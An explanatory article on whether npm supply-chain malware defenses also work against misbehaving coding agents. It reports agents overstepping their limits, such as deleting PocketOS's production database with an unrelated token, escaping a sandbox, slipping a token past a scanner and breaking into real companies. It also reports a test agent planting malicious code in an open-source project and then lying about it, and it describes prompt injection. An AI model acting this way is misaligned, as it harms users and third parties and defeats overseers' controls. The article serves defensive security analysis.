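# Do Defenses Against Supply Chain Malware Work on Misbehaving Coding Agents?

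## What does it mean for a malware defense to transfer to a coding agent?

Supply chain malware is harmful code that reaches its victims inside software they chose to install. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, running commands, editing files and calling online services. Although criminals write the malware and developers pay for the agents, both run on developers' computers and on the servers that build software, where they can reach the same passwords and keys. In 2025 and 2026, self-spreading malicious packages stole such keys from thousands of machines, and coding agents used keys without permission, with no attacker directing them. Security teams already have defenses against malicious packages. Whether each defense also works against a misbehaving agent depends on the assumptions about the adversary on which it was built.

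### Packages, build servers and credentials

Nearly all programs include code that their own developers didn't write. Much of this code comes in packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people maintain. A package that a project relies on is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a project that names a handful of packages can end up installing hundreds. Authors upload packages to a registry, a server from which anyone can download them. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, which is also the name of the tool that downloads packages from it.

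Installing a package can run code as well as copy files. NodeSource, a company that supports users of JavaScript on servers, explains that npm lets package authors attach install scripts, which are commands that run automatically on the installing machine. These scripts have legitimate uses. For example, a library partly written in C++ may have to compile that part for the machine's operating system. But install scripts are also useful to attackers, because they run with the access of whoever started the installation, usually before anybody has looked at the package. They ran by default until July 2026, when GitHub, which runs npm, announced npm version 12 in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). In that version, a dependency's scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them.

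Software is often installed with nobody at the keyboard. A build server downloads a project's dependencies, compiles and tests the code, and often publishes the result, typically each time a developer submits a change. To publish, it needs credentials, which are tokens, keys or passwords that let their holder act on a system. Developers also need credentials on their own machines to fetch private code, log in to a cloud provider or query a database. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan call developer environments a weak point because developers have to work with elevated privileges and a lot of freedom, so harmful code that starts there can spread a long way.

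A program that can read a developer's files will also very often find credentials it can log in with. The security company GitGuardian examined 6,943 machines that a package worm called Shai-Hulud had compromised. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid, and each valid secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine (The Hacker News, 2026). GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) adds that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and that 59% were build servers rather than personal workstations. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* reports an average of 150 secrets per developer machine in another GitGuardian sample, but warns against treating that figure as universal. It also notes that many of the secrets were in the history files of coding agents. GitGuardian sells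 tools for finding secrets, and its samples differ too much to yield one typical number.

### What a coding agent is, and whose access it uses

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around it that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses "agent" for the model and the harness working together. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

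Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model writes a request to run the tests. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and passes it to the operating system, which runs the tests. The model then reads the output, say two failures and fourteen passes, before choosing its next step. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe this loop, which repeats until the model stops requesting tools and answers the user. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of actions in one run.

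An error message enters the agent's loop like any other output. If a command fails because the agent lacks access, the agent may then ask the user a question or try another way to reach the same goal.

The operating system usually can't distinguish a coding agent from its user. As Gyorffy points out in *Your coding agent has your keys*, a local agent is just another process under the user's account, so ordinary file permissions can't separate its commands from the user's own. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term ambient authority for the credentials, network access and privileges that an agent gets from its environment rather than from its task. Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with ten runs per condition. In 40% of runs, the agent used a general command shell where plain file access would have been enough. In the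 scenario that left secrets in the agent's environment, every run without a safeguard ended in unsafe behavior. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out the problem, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the results do confirm that the agent has this access.

Coding agents commonly run with their user's access, mostly for convenience. An agent that installs packages, runs tests and submits changes needs much of that access, and someone would have to work out and maintain a narrower set of permissions. The alternative is a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, when on, covers only shell commands, while some helper programs keep the user's full access. Claude Code instead asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's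 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Local versions of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, have no network access by default and can write only in the current workspace. So an agent can run with less access than its user has, but it commonly doesn't because of defaults and habit, and because users widen the limits when work stalls.

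### Three ways an agent can do harm

Hijacking is the kind of misbehavior that most resembles ordinary malware. A coding agent reads web pages, documentation and other people's code, all of which reach the model as text, just as the user's instructions do. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection, and an agent that follows them has been hijacked. Goel describes a case in which a project's documentation leads an agent to send credentials to an outside server, without any flaw in the software. Although the route is new, there is still a human attacker who picked the target, wants the stolen data and needs a channel to receive it. Defenders can look for that person's text, server or account.

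A coding agent can overstep while pursuing its user's task, without any attacker involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of authorization, not skill, because an agent can complete the job and still cause damage along the way. The paper defines an action as overeager if the request didn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive places, such as the folder that holds a user's private keys. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory. The cautious agent removes two junk files and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes the only copy of a set of production credentials.

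In an incident closer to theft, from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching the machine's settings for other tokens without asking. Anthropic lists honest mistakes as a separate cause, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. They are grouped with overstepping here because the agent is still doing the user's task and no attacker is involved.

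Some of this behavior may come from unclear instructions. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that were identical except for a passage spelling out what the user consented to. The agent was overeager in 0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. This suggests that stating what the user permits could prevent the behavior, but in another experiment an explicit rule did not stop every model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model continue each one, steering the agent toward a read-only file that the task required it to edit. Depending on the model, agents tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Many may have taken it for a broken setting. Lim and Neo then added a written project rule against editing such files or changing their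 permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still went around the protection in 13 sessions, in at least one of them after acknowledging the rule.

Finally, an agent might pursue goals that neither its user nor an attacker gave it. Lim and Neo distinguish this kind of scheming or sabotage from overeagerness by whose goal the action serves, since an overeager agent is still trying to get the user's work done. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not currently see scheming or sabotage in practice, though it tests for them in every model it releases.

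The documented incidents are cases of overstepping. The most serious occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even that incident began with assigned cybersecurity evaluations. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of those assignments, so what counts as overstepping is less clear in practice than in theory.

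The discussion below covers both overstepping agents and agents with their own aims. An unsanctioned action is anything either kind of agent does outside what its operator allowed, without an outside attacker directing it. The comparison includes agents with their own aims, despite the lack of incidents, because a defense that works on an agent trying only to finish its task may work just because that agent has little reason to hide what it is doing.

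### The transfer test

Security specialists have some reason to expect malware defenses to carry over to coding agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar lessons from the Hugging Face incident, such as isolating whatever executes code and watching the credentials. It identifies only the operator's speed and autonomy as new. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue similarly that many serious failures of coding harnesses are classical operating-system problems, which agents merely accelerate by chaining tools together. Both claims are about techniques, but a defense can target the right technique and still depend on an assumption about who is using it, for example that the intruder will give up when blocked or has never been on the machine before.

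We can therefore test whether a defense transfers by listing its assumptions about the adversary and checking whether each holds for a coding agent. If they all hold, the defense transfers unchanged. If some do not, but the defense can be rebuilt to work without them, it transfers with changes. If it cannot be rebuilt this way, it does not transfer. The answer may differ between an agent that oversteps and one with its own aims, so anyone applying the test needs to specify which kind they mean.

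A simple case is the rule that blocks a known malicious file by its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical copies give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Once researchers have identified a malicious file they publish its hash, and security software elsewhere refuses any file that matches. The rule assumes that the harm arrives as a file, that somebody has already met this file and reported it, and that the next victim will receive an exact copy. Malicious packages often oblige, because a registry hands the same file to everyone who asks for a given version. (An attacker can alter the file and publish again, so the rule lags behind even there.)

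None of these assumptions holds for an agent that oversteps. Hegelich and colleagues describe the harness as running under the operator's identity and using the machine's ordinary tools. Those tools are legitimate files, and blocking them would also stop the developer's work. The harm comes from a sequence of commands that the model composed for one task on one machine, so there may be no earlier victim and no second copy. The rule therefore fails against the agent, though it still stops a known malicious package that the agent tries to install, because the adversary is then the package.

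One could try to fix the rule by listing forbidden commands instead of forbidden files. Hegelich and colleagues tested fixed text patterns of this sort on 120 simulated attacks and 120 harmless operations. The patterns blocked 44% of the attacks and none of the harmless operations. That figure is not an estimate for overstepping agents, because the attacks model an outside adversary and the team was comparing the patterns with its own rival design. But overstepping agents could also get past such patterns, since there is usually more than one way to write a command that has the same effect.

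Other defenses do not depend on recognizing anything, because they limit what any program can reach, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. Three of them matter most for coding agents:

- **Least privilege** means giving a program only the access its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975.
- **Secret isolation** means keeping credentials where the program that benefits from them cannot read them. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues a more limited credential inside it.
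- **Egress filtering** means restricting which outside systems a program can send data to. OpenAI (2026) applies it to its own staff's use of Codex, with a list of allowed destinations, a list of blocked ones, and a request for approval when an unfamiliar one comes up.

These defenses depend on one another. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why to combine file limits with network limits: an agent with open network access can send out the keys it reads, and one with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and reach the network.

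## How do malicious packages steal credentials, and what stops them?

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, or self-replicating programs, that spread through npm packages. They steal whatever credentials they find on an infected developer's machine or build server. If any of those credentials allow publishing packages, the worms use them to release infected versions of the victim's own packages, which then infect whoever installs them.

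GitHub learned of the first wave on September 14, 2025, and removed more than 500 packages, according to the company's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count of 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads for a second wave that November. In May 2026, people claiming ties to a group called TeamPCP released the worm's source code and invited others to modify it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Copycats followed, including ChainDrop, a campaign that began in August 2026 and in October reached the software kit for Tensorlake, a cloud sandbox service.

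Counts of the packages ChainDrop infected vary by source. TechRadar cites the security company Aikido's count of at least 868 packages in 1,381 versions. Checkmarx, another security company, counted 443 packages in 2,335 versions while the worm was still spreading. TechRadar also mentions two billion monthly downloads, but that figure is the packages' normal download volume, not the number of people who installed an infected version.

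IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025) reports that the second Shai-Hulud wave exposed about 400,000 raw secrets in 30,000 public repositories, but a scanning tool could verify only about 10,000 of them. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* traces the data to 1,195 organizations and reports that some valuable credentials still worked more than 72 hours after the attack became public. Nobody seems to have counted all the infected machines, so GitGuardian's count of 6,943 is best read as a minimum.

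### A stolen account

An attacker first needs to publish under a name that people trust. ChainDrop began with the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a popular package for storing data. Cycode, a security company, dates the first malicious change to 09:02 UTC on August 4 and the infected npm release to 09:35. How the attacker got into the account is still unconfirmed. The Tensorlake attack was slower. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that malicious files entered the project's repository under a maintainer's name on October 7, and the project's own release process published them a day later.

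One defense is to use short-lived credentials, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Maintainers used to publish with tokens that stayed valid for months, and anyone with a copy could use them. With trusted publishing, the build server proves to npm which project it is building, and npm issues a short-lived token. This defense assumes that the attacker is outside the build and that npm can tell projects apart.

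Both assumptions failed in 2026. In May, attackers exploited a misconfigured build process at TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, to get their code into the build that publishes its releases. Akamai, a network and security company, explains that the worm took tokens from the build server's memory and exchanged them for publishing credentials. The tokens' short lifetimes didn't prevent this, because the worm used them immediately. Separately, the company Bloom Security found that npm identified a project by its repository's name, which can change hands, instead of its permanent ID. GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported it (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

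Another defense is staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026. A new release waits until someone approves it with a second authentication factor. GitHub describes the feature as opt-in. It should stop a worm that has only a publishing token. It would help less in a case like Tensorlake's, where the malicious code was already in the project's main branch, unless the maintainer examined the release before approving it.

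### Scanners and lockfiles

Until July 2026, publishing to npm made a package available worldwide within seconds. In Linux distributions such as Debian, a volunteer packages each new version, and it goes through a testing stage before most users get it. Registries such as npm never had that delay, and several recent defenses try to add one.

Since July 2026, npm has scanned every new release before anyone can install it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) reports a typical delay of about five minutes, after which npm publishes the release, blocks it or holds it for manual review. Scanning depends on malicious code being recognizable before it runs, and on the scanner checking for the right signs.

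The new scanner has already missed malicious code that should have been easy to catch. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Aikido found four npm releases whose malicious code had the same hash as code from a wave in May. Researchers had published that hash months earlier.

Disguised code is harder to detect. Datadog, a monitoring company that makes a package scanner, acknowledges that scanners detect malware only if they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. Language models are more flexible, but Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* found that their success depends on the code. Claude, for example, quickly recognized readable malware from the 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes npm's new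 scans but complains that GitHub's existing technology let hundreds of malicious packages a day stay published.

A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including the dependencies of dependencies, so that later installations fetch the same files. This protects the project from malicious releases published after its versions were locked, without anyone having to inspect the code. This protection works only if the recorded versions were clean and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match.

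pnpm, an alternative to npm that downloads from the same registry, did not always reject a package whose hash differed from the recorded one. Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.4* that an ordinary installation used to log the mismatch, fetch the package information again and overwrite the recorded hash. A mismatch now stops the installation.

Lockfiles also protect only until the next update, and many projects update automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that 56% of the schedules set for Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, were daily. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulated malicious updates across npm and found evidence against fixing only the versions of direct dependencies as a security measure, although it found a benefit if the most important packages fixed their versions in a coordinated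 way.

### How quickly does anyone notice?

A cooldown is a waiting period before a newly published version may be installed. It works only if someone discovers a malicious release and gets it removed before the period ends.

Older studies found that registries can be slow to remove malicious packages. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that 20% of the malicious packages had stayed in registries for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. The longest-lived example in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), an abandoned package that someone had taken over, lasted 1,216 days.

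Recent attacks on popular packages ended much sooner. Of ten supply chain attacks that the engineer William Woodruff examined, eight had a window of less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). The malicious Nx packages were available for four to five hours. In ChainDrop, the first and last known malicious releases were less than 15 hours apart, according to the times in GitGuardian (2026). StepSecurity, which sells detection tools, reports that it caught a smaller wave in April 2026 within minutes. Socket published *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) before 03:00 UTC on October 8, the day of the Tensorlake release.

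Some malware may still go undetected for more than a day, despite these numbers. A worm that takes over famous packages and publishes hundreds of versions is easy to notice, and several companies compete to report it first, whereas the 2020 studies included obscure packages that few people had reason to inspect. Every such dataset also leaves out malware that nobody has found. A cooldown therefore works well against attacks that spread fast and attract attention, but poorly when an attacker's code stays hidden for longer than the wait.

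Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, analyzed detection times in GitHub's database of security advisories and recommends waiting eight days before installing a new release. pnpm waits one day by default because people usually detect malware quickly, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. Dependabot now waits three days by default but lets security fixes through immediately, because delaying them would leave a known flaw open. npm has offered a cooldown since February 2026 but leaves it off by default, according to stephane-robert.info.

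Defaults matter because few projects choose a cooldown themselves. By April 2026, only 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted Dependabot's cooldown, and most of the settings they examined used seven days. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes between March and July 2026 altered defaults instead of adding options, which seems like the right approach.

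Dependency cooldowns can work even if everybody uses them, because security companies inspect new releases without needing to be victims, and a universal one-week cooldown would give them a week to do it. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting protects one project only because another gets hit first, so if everybody waited a week, everybody would install the malware a week later. This objection is stronger for malware that looks harmless to a scanner and behaves maliciously only on a real developer's machine, since someone then has to be attacked before others are warned.

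### Code that runs during installation

The Tensorlake release contained an install script that started a disguised loader, which then started the worm. Socket observes that almost every npm worm and credential stealer since late 2025 has also run at installation, before any application loaded the package.

Disabling install scripts stops packages from using them to run code during installation. pnpm made this change in January 2025, and npm 12 has done the same since July 8, 2026. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the block also covers packages with parts that npm would otherwise compile automatically. Some projects will need to exempt some of these packages, which allows the exempted packages to run code during installation again.

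ChainDrop spread through install scripts four weeks after npm 12 came out, so many machines were evidently still running older versions or had allowed the scripts. Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop malicious code in the body of the package, which can run when a program or test first loads it. This gives a defender more time to notice the code, but not much if tests start right after installation, as they often do on a build server.

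Isolated installation is designed to limit the harm when malicious code runs. The package manager runs in a sandbox that contains no credentials and can connect only to the registry, so a malicious script has no credentials to steal and cannot send data anywhere else. The defense depends on the installed files being harmless, because they usually run later outside the sandbox. If the developer starts the application with full access to the machine, malicious code that stayed inactive during installation will have that access too.

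The Tensorlake variant of Shai-Hulud can also get around a brief period of isolation. It writes settings files for Claude Code and the editor VS Code into every repository it can reach, so that it runs again when someone opens the project. Removing the infected package doesn't remove those files. So an isolated installation also needs to keep the package from changing the project, and the developer needs to discard the sandbox afterwards.

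### The search, and where the secrets go

Once running, the worm goes through a list of places where developers' tools keep credentials. GitGuardian compared the ChainDrop version with the source code released in May and found that the list had grown from 189 locations to 469. Those totals combine three operating systems, so the worm searches fewer places on any one machine:

| Operating system | Locations in the May 2026 source code | Locations in ChainDrop |
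|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |

Many of the new locations belong to cloud services, cryptocurrency wallets, build tools and coding agents, including Codex and Cursor. On Linux, the worm also searches every user's files if it has the privileges. Earlier versions read only the current user's files, so installing packages with administrator rights is now more dangerous. The worm also queries cloud accounts and dedicated secret stores, using whatever access it finds.

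Malware that searches a fixed list of locations can't find credentials that aren't stored there. Removing old credentials therefore helps, as does moving current ones to a credential broker, a separate service that adds them to approved requests. Both defenses work on malware that every earlier check missed, because neither depends on recognizing it.

After stealing secrets, the Shai-Hulud worm commonly posts them in public GitHub repositories. Developers' machines connect to GitHub all day, so a filter that blocks unfamiliar destinations would not stop this. The Tensorlake variant tries the attacker's own server first and uses GitHub as the fallback. It looks up the server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, so taking down one server doesn't permanently cut the connection. GitHub is testing a firewall for its build servers, but the preview only records outbound traffic and doesn't block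 it yet.

### Publishing under the victim's name

Once the worm has a publishing credential, it downloads the victim's packages, adds itself to them, raises their version numbers and publishes them. The November 2025 version did this for up to 100 packages per victim, according to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*. In May 2026, attackers used one compromised account to publish 639 malicious package versions in an hour.

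Provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built, should make such forgeries visible. If an attacker publishes from a laptop with a stolen token, the attestation is missing or names the wrong source, and an installer that checks attestations will refuse the package.

Several reports claimed that infected packages carried valid attestations, and SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security, confirms this for the 84 malicious TanStack files. The attestations named the correct repository and build process because the malicious code had run inside that process and used its identity to sign. An installer that required the expected builder would have accepted the files. For Tensorlake, Socket's researchers found that the worm creates attestations for the packages it republishes. GitGuardian thinks attackers use attestations in response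 to the defenses that registries added.

An attestation thus proves where a package came from, but not that the place was free of compromise. SLSA defines levels of assurance, and npm's attestations meet level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires that builds can't influence one another or reach the signing key. According to SLSA, a level 3 service would have blocked the method used against TanStack, in which one build contaminated another. Even level 3 would not help if the malicious code were in the project's source, as it was at Tensorlake, because the attestation would be an accurate record of a harmful package.

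Ordinary monitoring might have caught the malicious TanStack packages, which the signatures missed. Both builds that published them ended with an error because a test failed. An alert for releases from failed builds could have shortened the exposure by hours.

### What happens when a victim revokes a stolen token

Immediately revoking a stolen token, the normal response, can be dangerous with recent malware variants. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) states that revoking a stolen GitHub token makes the worm delete the user's entire home directory.

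The Hacker News describes a monitor that repeatedly checks whether a stolen token still works and, if it doesn't, runs code that the attacker supplies. The Hacker News calls a destructive result likely, but the result can vary because the attacker chooses the code. File deletion is well documented, but under a different condition. The November 2025 worm tried to delete the user's files if it could not log in to GitHub or find tokens to steal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the evidence doesn't show this happened in every infection.

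Cycode recommends disabling the monitor and everything else the worm left behind before changing credentials, but the stolen credentials keep working in the meantime. SANS Internet Storm Center advises rebuilding infected build servers from scratch instead of cleaning them, because a list of known traces may be incomplete. Rebuilding is much easier for a build server that holds nothing unique than for a developer's laptop with a week of unsaved work.

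### Malware that calls a coding agent

Three weeks before the first Shai-Hulud wave, an attack on Nx combined a malicious package with a coding agent. Attackers published infected versions at 22:32 UTC on August 26, 2025. npm received an alert at 02:44 and removed them within an hour, according to the timeline in *Dependency cooldowns*. Before the removal, the malware took SSH keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials from thousands of developers. It also tried to search each machine using AI command-line tools already installed there.

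A coding agent could help malware find more credentials. Shai-Hulud's list covers only places its developers thought of, whereas a language model can read an unfamiliar project and work out where its keys are. The malware can also be smaller and look less suspicious, since a plain-English request replaces part of the search code. However, the attacker depends on a model that may refuse, misunderstand the request or not be installed. The Nx malware tried using coding agents this way, but that doesn't show that it found more credentials.

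This is close to hijacking, but the malware starts the agent and gives it instructions as the user would, whereas a hijacked agent comes across the attacker's text while working. A defense against prompt injection that teaches an agent to distrust web pages and documentation would therefore miss this attack.

The package defenses still apply, because the attack begins with an infected package. A one-day cooldown would have kept out the infected Nx versions. Blocking install scripts would have stopped malware that started at installation, including its use of the agent. The agent also gives the malware little additional access. Both run under the user's account, so the malware could already read whatever the agent can, unless the agent has its own permissions in an outside service. Keeping secrets out of that account's reach protects them from both the malware and the agent.

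### Packages that an agent installs

Coding agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's machine, according to figures Adebayo gives from Bloom Security, which sells protection for such installations. The figure of 350 is doubtful because the same article puts developer machines at two or three direct installations a day, or fewer than 100 a month. Even the lower figures are more than most people would review one by one.

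For these packages, the defenses transfer to agents unchanged. Suppose an agent needs a library for reading spreadsheets and asks npm to install it. The registry has already scanned the release. The cooldown skips a version published this morning and selects last month's. npm doesn't run the install script. These steps rely on others examining the same file, on the attacker being in a hurry, and on the harmful code running at installation, none of which depends on who typed the command. An attacker who poisons a package usually can't tell whether a person or an agent will install it, and publishes the same file for both. Under the transfer test, the adversary is still the package, and the agent is an ordinary user of the registry.

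The defenses have to work more often when agents install packages. A developer may hesitate over an unfamiliar name, but an agent in the middle of a task may install the package and run the tests within seconds. Language models also sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and an attacker who anticipates such a name can register it. A cooldown on new packages helps if the attacker registered the name recently. A company can also let agents install only approved packages, which protects against names registered long ago too.

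These protections only work while they are switched on. Cooldowns and script blocking are often settings in a project file, which an agent can usually edit. If an installation fails because a script is blocked, an obvious fix is to allow the script, and the agents that Lim and Neo tested often worked around protected files. The harm would still come from the package, but the agent would have removed the protection against it. Administrators can prevent this by keeping the settings where the agent can't change them and by enforcing the cooldown on a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores public packages. Whether such vetting could also catch a misbehaving agent is a separate question, since an agent doesn't arrive as a fixed file that others have already examined.

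## What have coding agents done to get credentials and access?

A package worm collects credentials because someone programmed it to, whereas the coding agents in the cases below were working on other tasks when they used credentials or access that nobody had given them. The Hugging Face compromise is the best known of these cases, but it was not the first.

### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live production database those companies depend on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

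The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens had no limits by operation or environment, so this one could also delete production data. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. It also stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too.

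The protections on the agent's side were written instructions. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in prompt and the project's own rules told the agent not to do anything destructive unless the user asked. But the rule the agent later quoted mentions only commands for git, the tool that tracks versions of code. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's later explanation is newly generated text, not a record of why it acted.

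PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of who they were. Crane wrote that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. Many retellings leave this out because Crane's post came first. The details of the incident still come mainly from Crane. He was angry with both vendors and says less about his own company's part, except that it would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do.

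PocketOS's setup doesn't seem to have been unusual. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) compares five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and finds the same failures recurring: the agent can read the credentials, the credentials permit far more than the task needs, and the safeguards run inside the agent they are meant to restrain.

### OpenAI's long-running model posts in public

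OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In one test, the model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

OpenAI had instructed the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results as a pull request (a proposed change) to a public GitHub project. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so it looked for a flaw, found one after an hour, and opened the pull request.

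Earlier models had given up on this step. The flaw was presumably already there, and the sandbox had looked adequate because no model had spent long enough trying to get out. A sandbox's record with one generation of agents is therefore poor evidence of how well it will contain the next. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. Releasing a training trick hurt nobody, but a secret posted the same way would have been just as hard to take back.

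In another run, a scanner blocked an attempt that contained an authentication token. The model then got the token past the scanner, stating openly that it intended to do so.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and replayed some of the runs in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, began logging in to other machines under its user's name, and tried without success to log in to machines belonging to other employees.

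### An attempted supply chain attack during a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two such networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

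AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of anything to get online. It had also deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that block dangerous activity in the public versions of these models. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a configuration mistake led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct.

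In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent had searched GitHub for words related to its task and apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise. It submitted the code as a pull request, invented people to vouch for it, and emailed the maintainers. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned its maintainer about the malware. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to back up its denial. The maintainer rejected the change.

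AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual outbound traffic. AISI stopped every run within an hour of noticing. The defenses that worked are familiar from open-source software: one person reading the code before accepting it, and another opening it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm, because preventing it depended on people being careful.

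This agent didn't need to steal credentials because it registered its own accounts. It also left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts, and agents in later runs found and followed these instructions. Restricting the agent's internet access would have prevented this, but keeping existing keys out of its reach would not have.

Willison isn't at all surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The setup explains how they could reach real people, but it explains less convincingly why an agent continued once a stranger had publicly called its code malware. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

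### Anthropic's evaluations reach real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face compromise, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews 141,006 evaluation runs and reports three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that a scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

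All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and had an open connection. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, as is normal for such tests.

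In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company with the same name online. It broke in, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to the later assessment, it also deleted records. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

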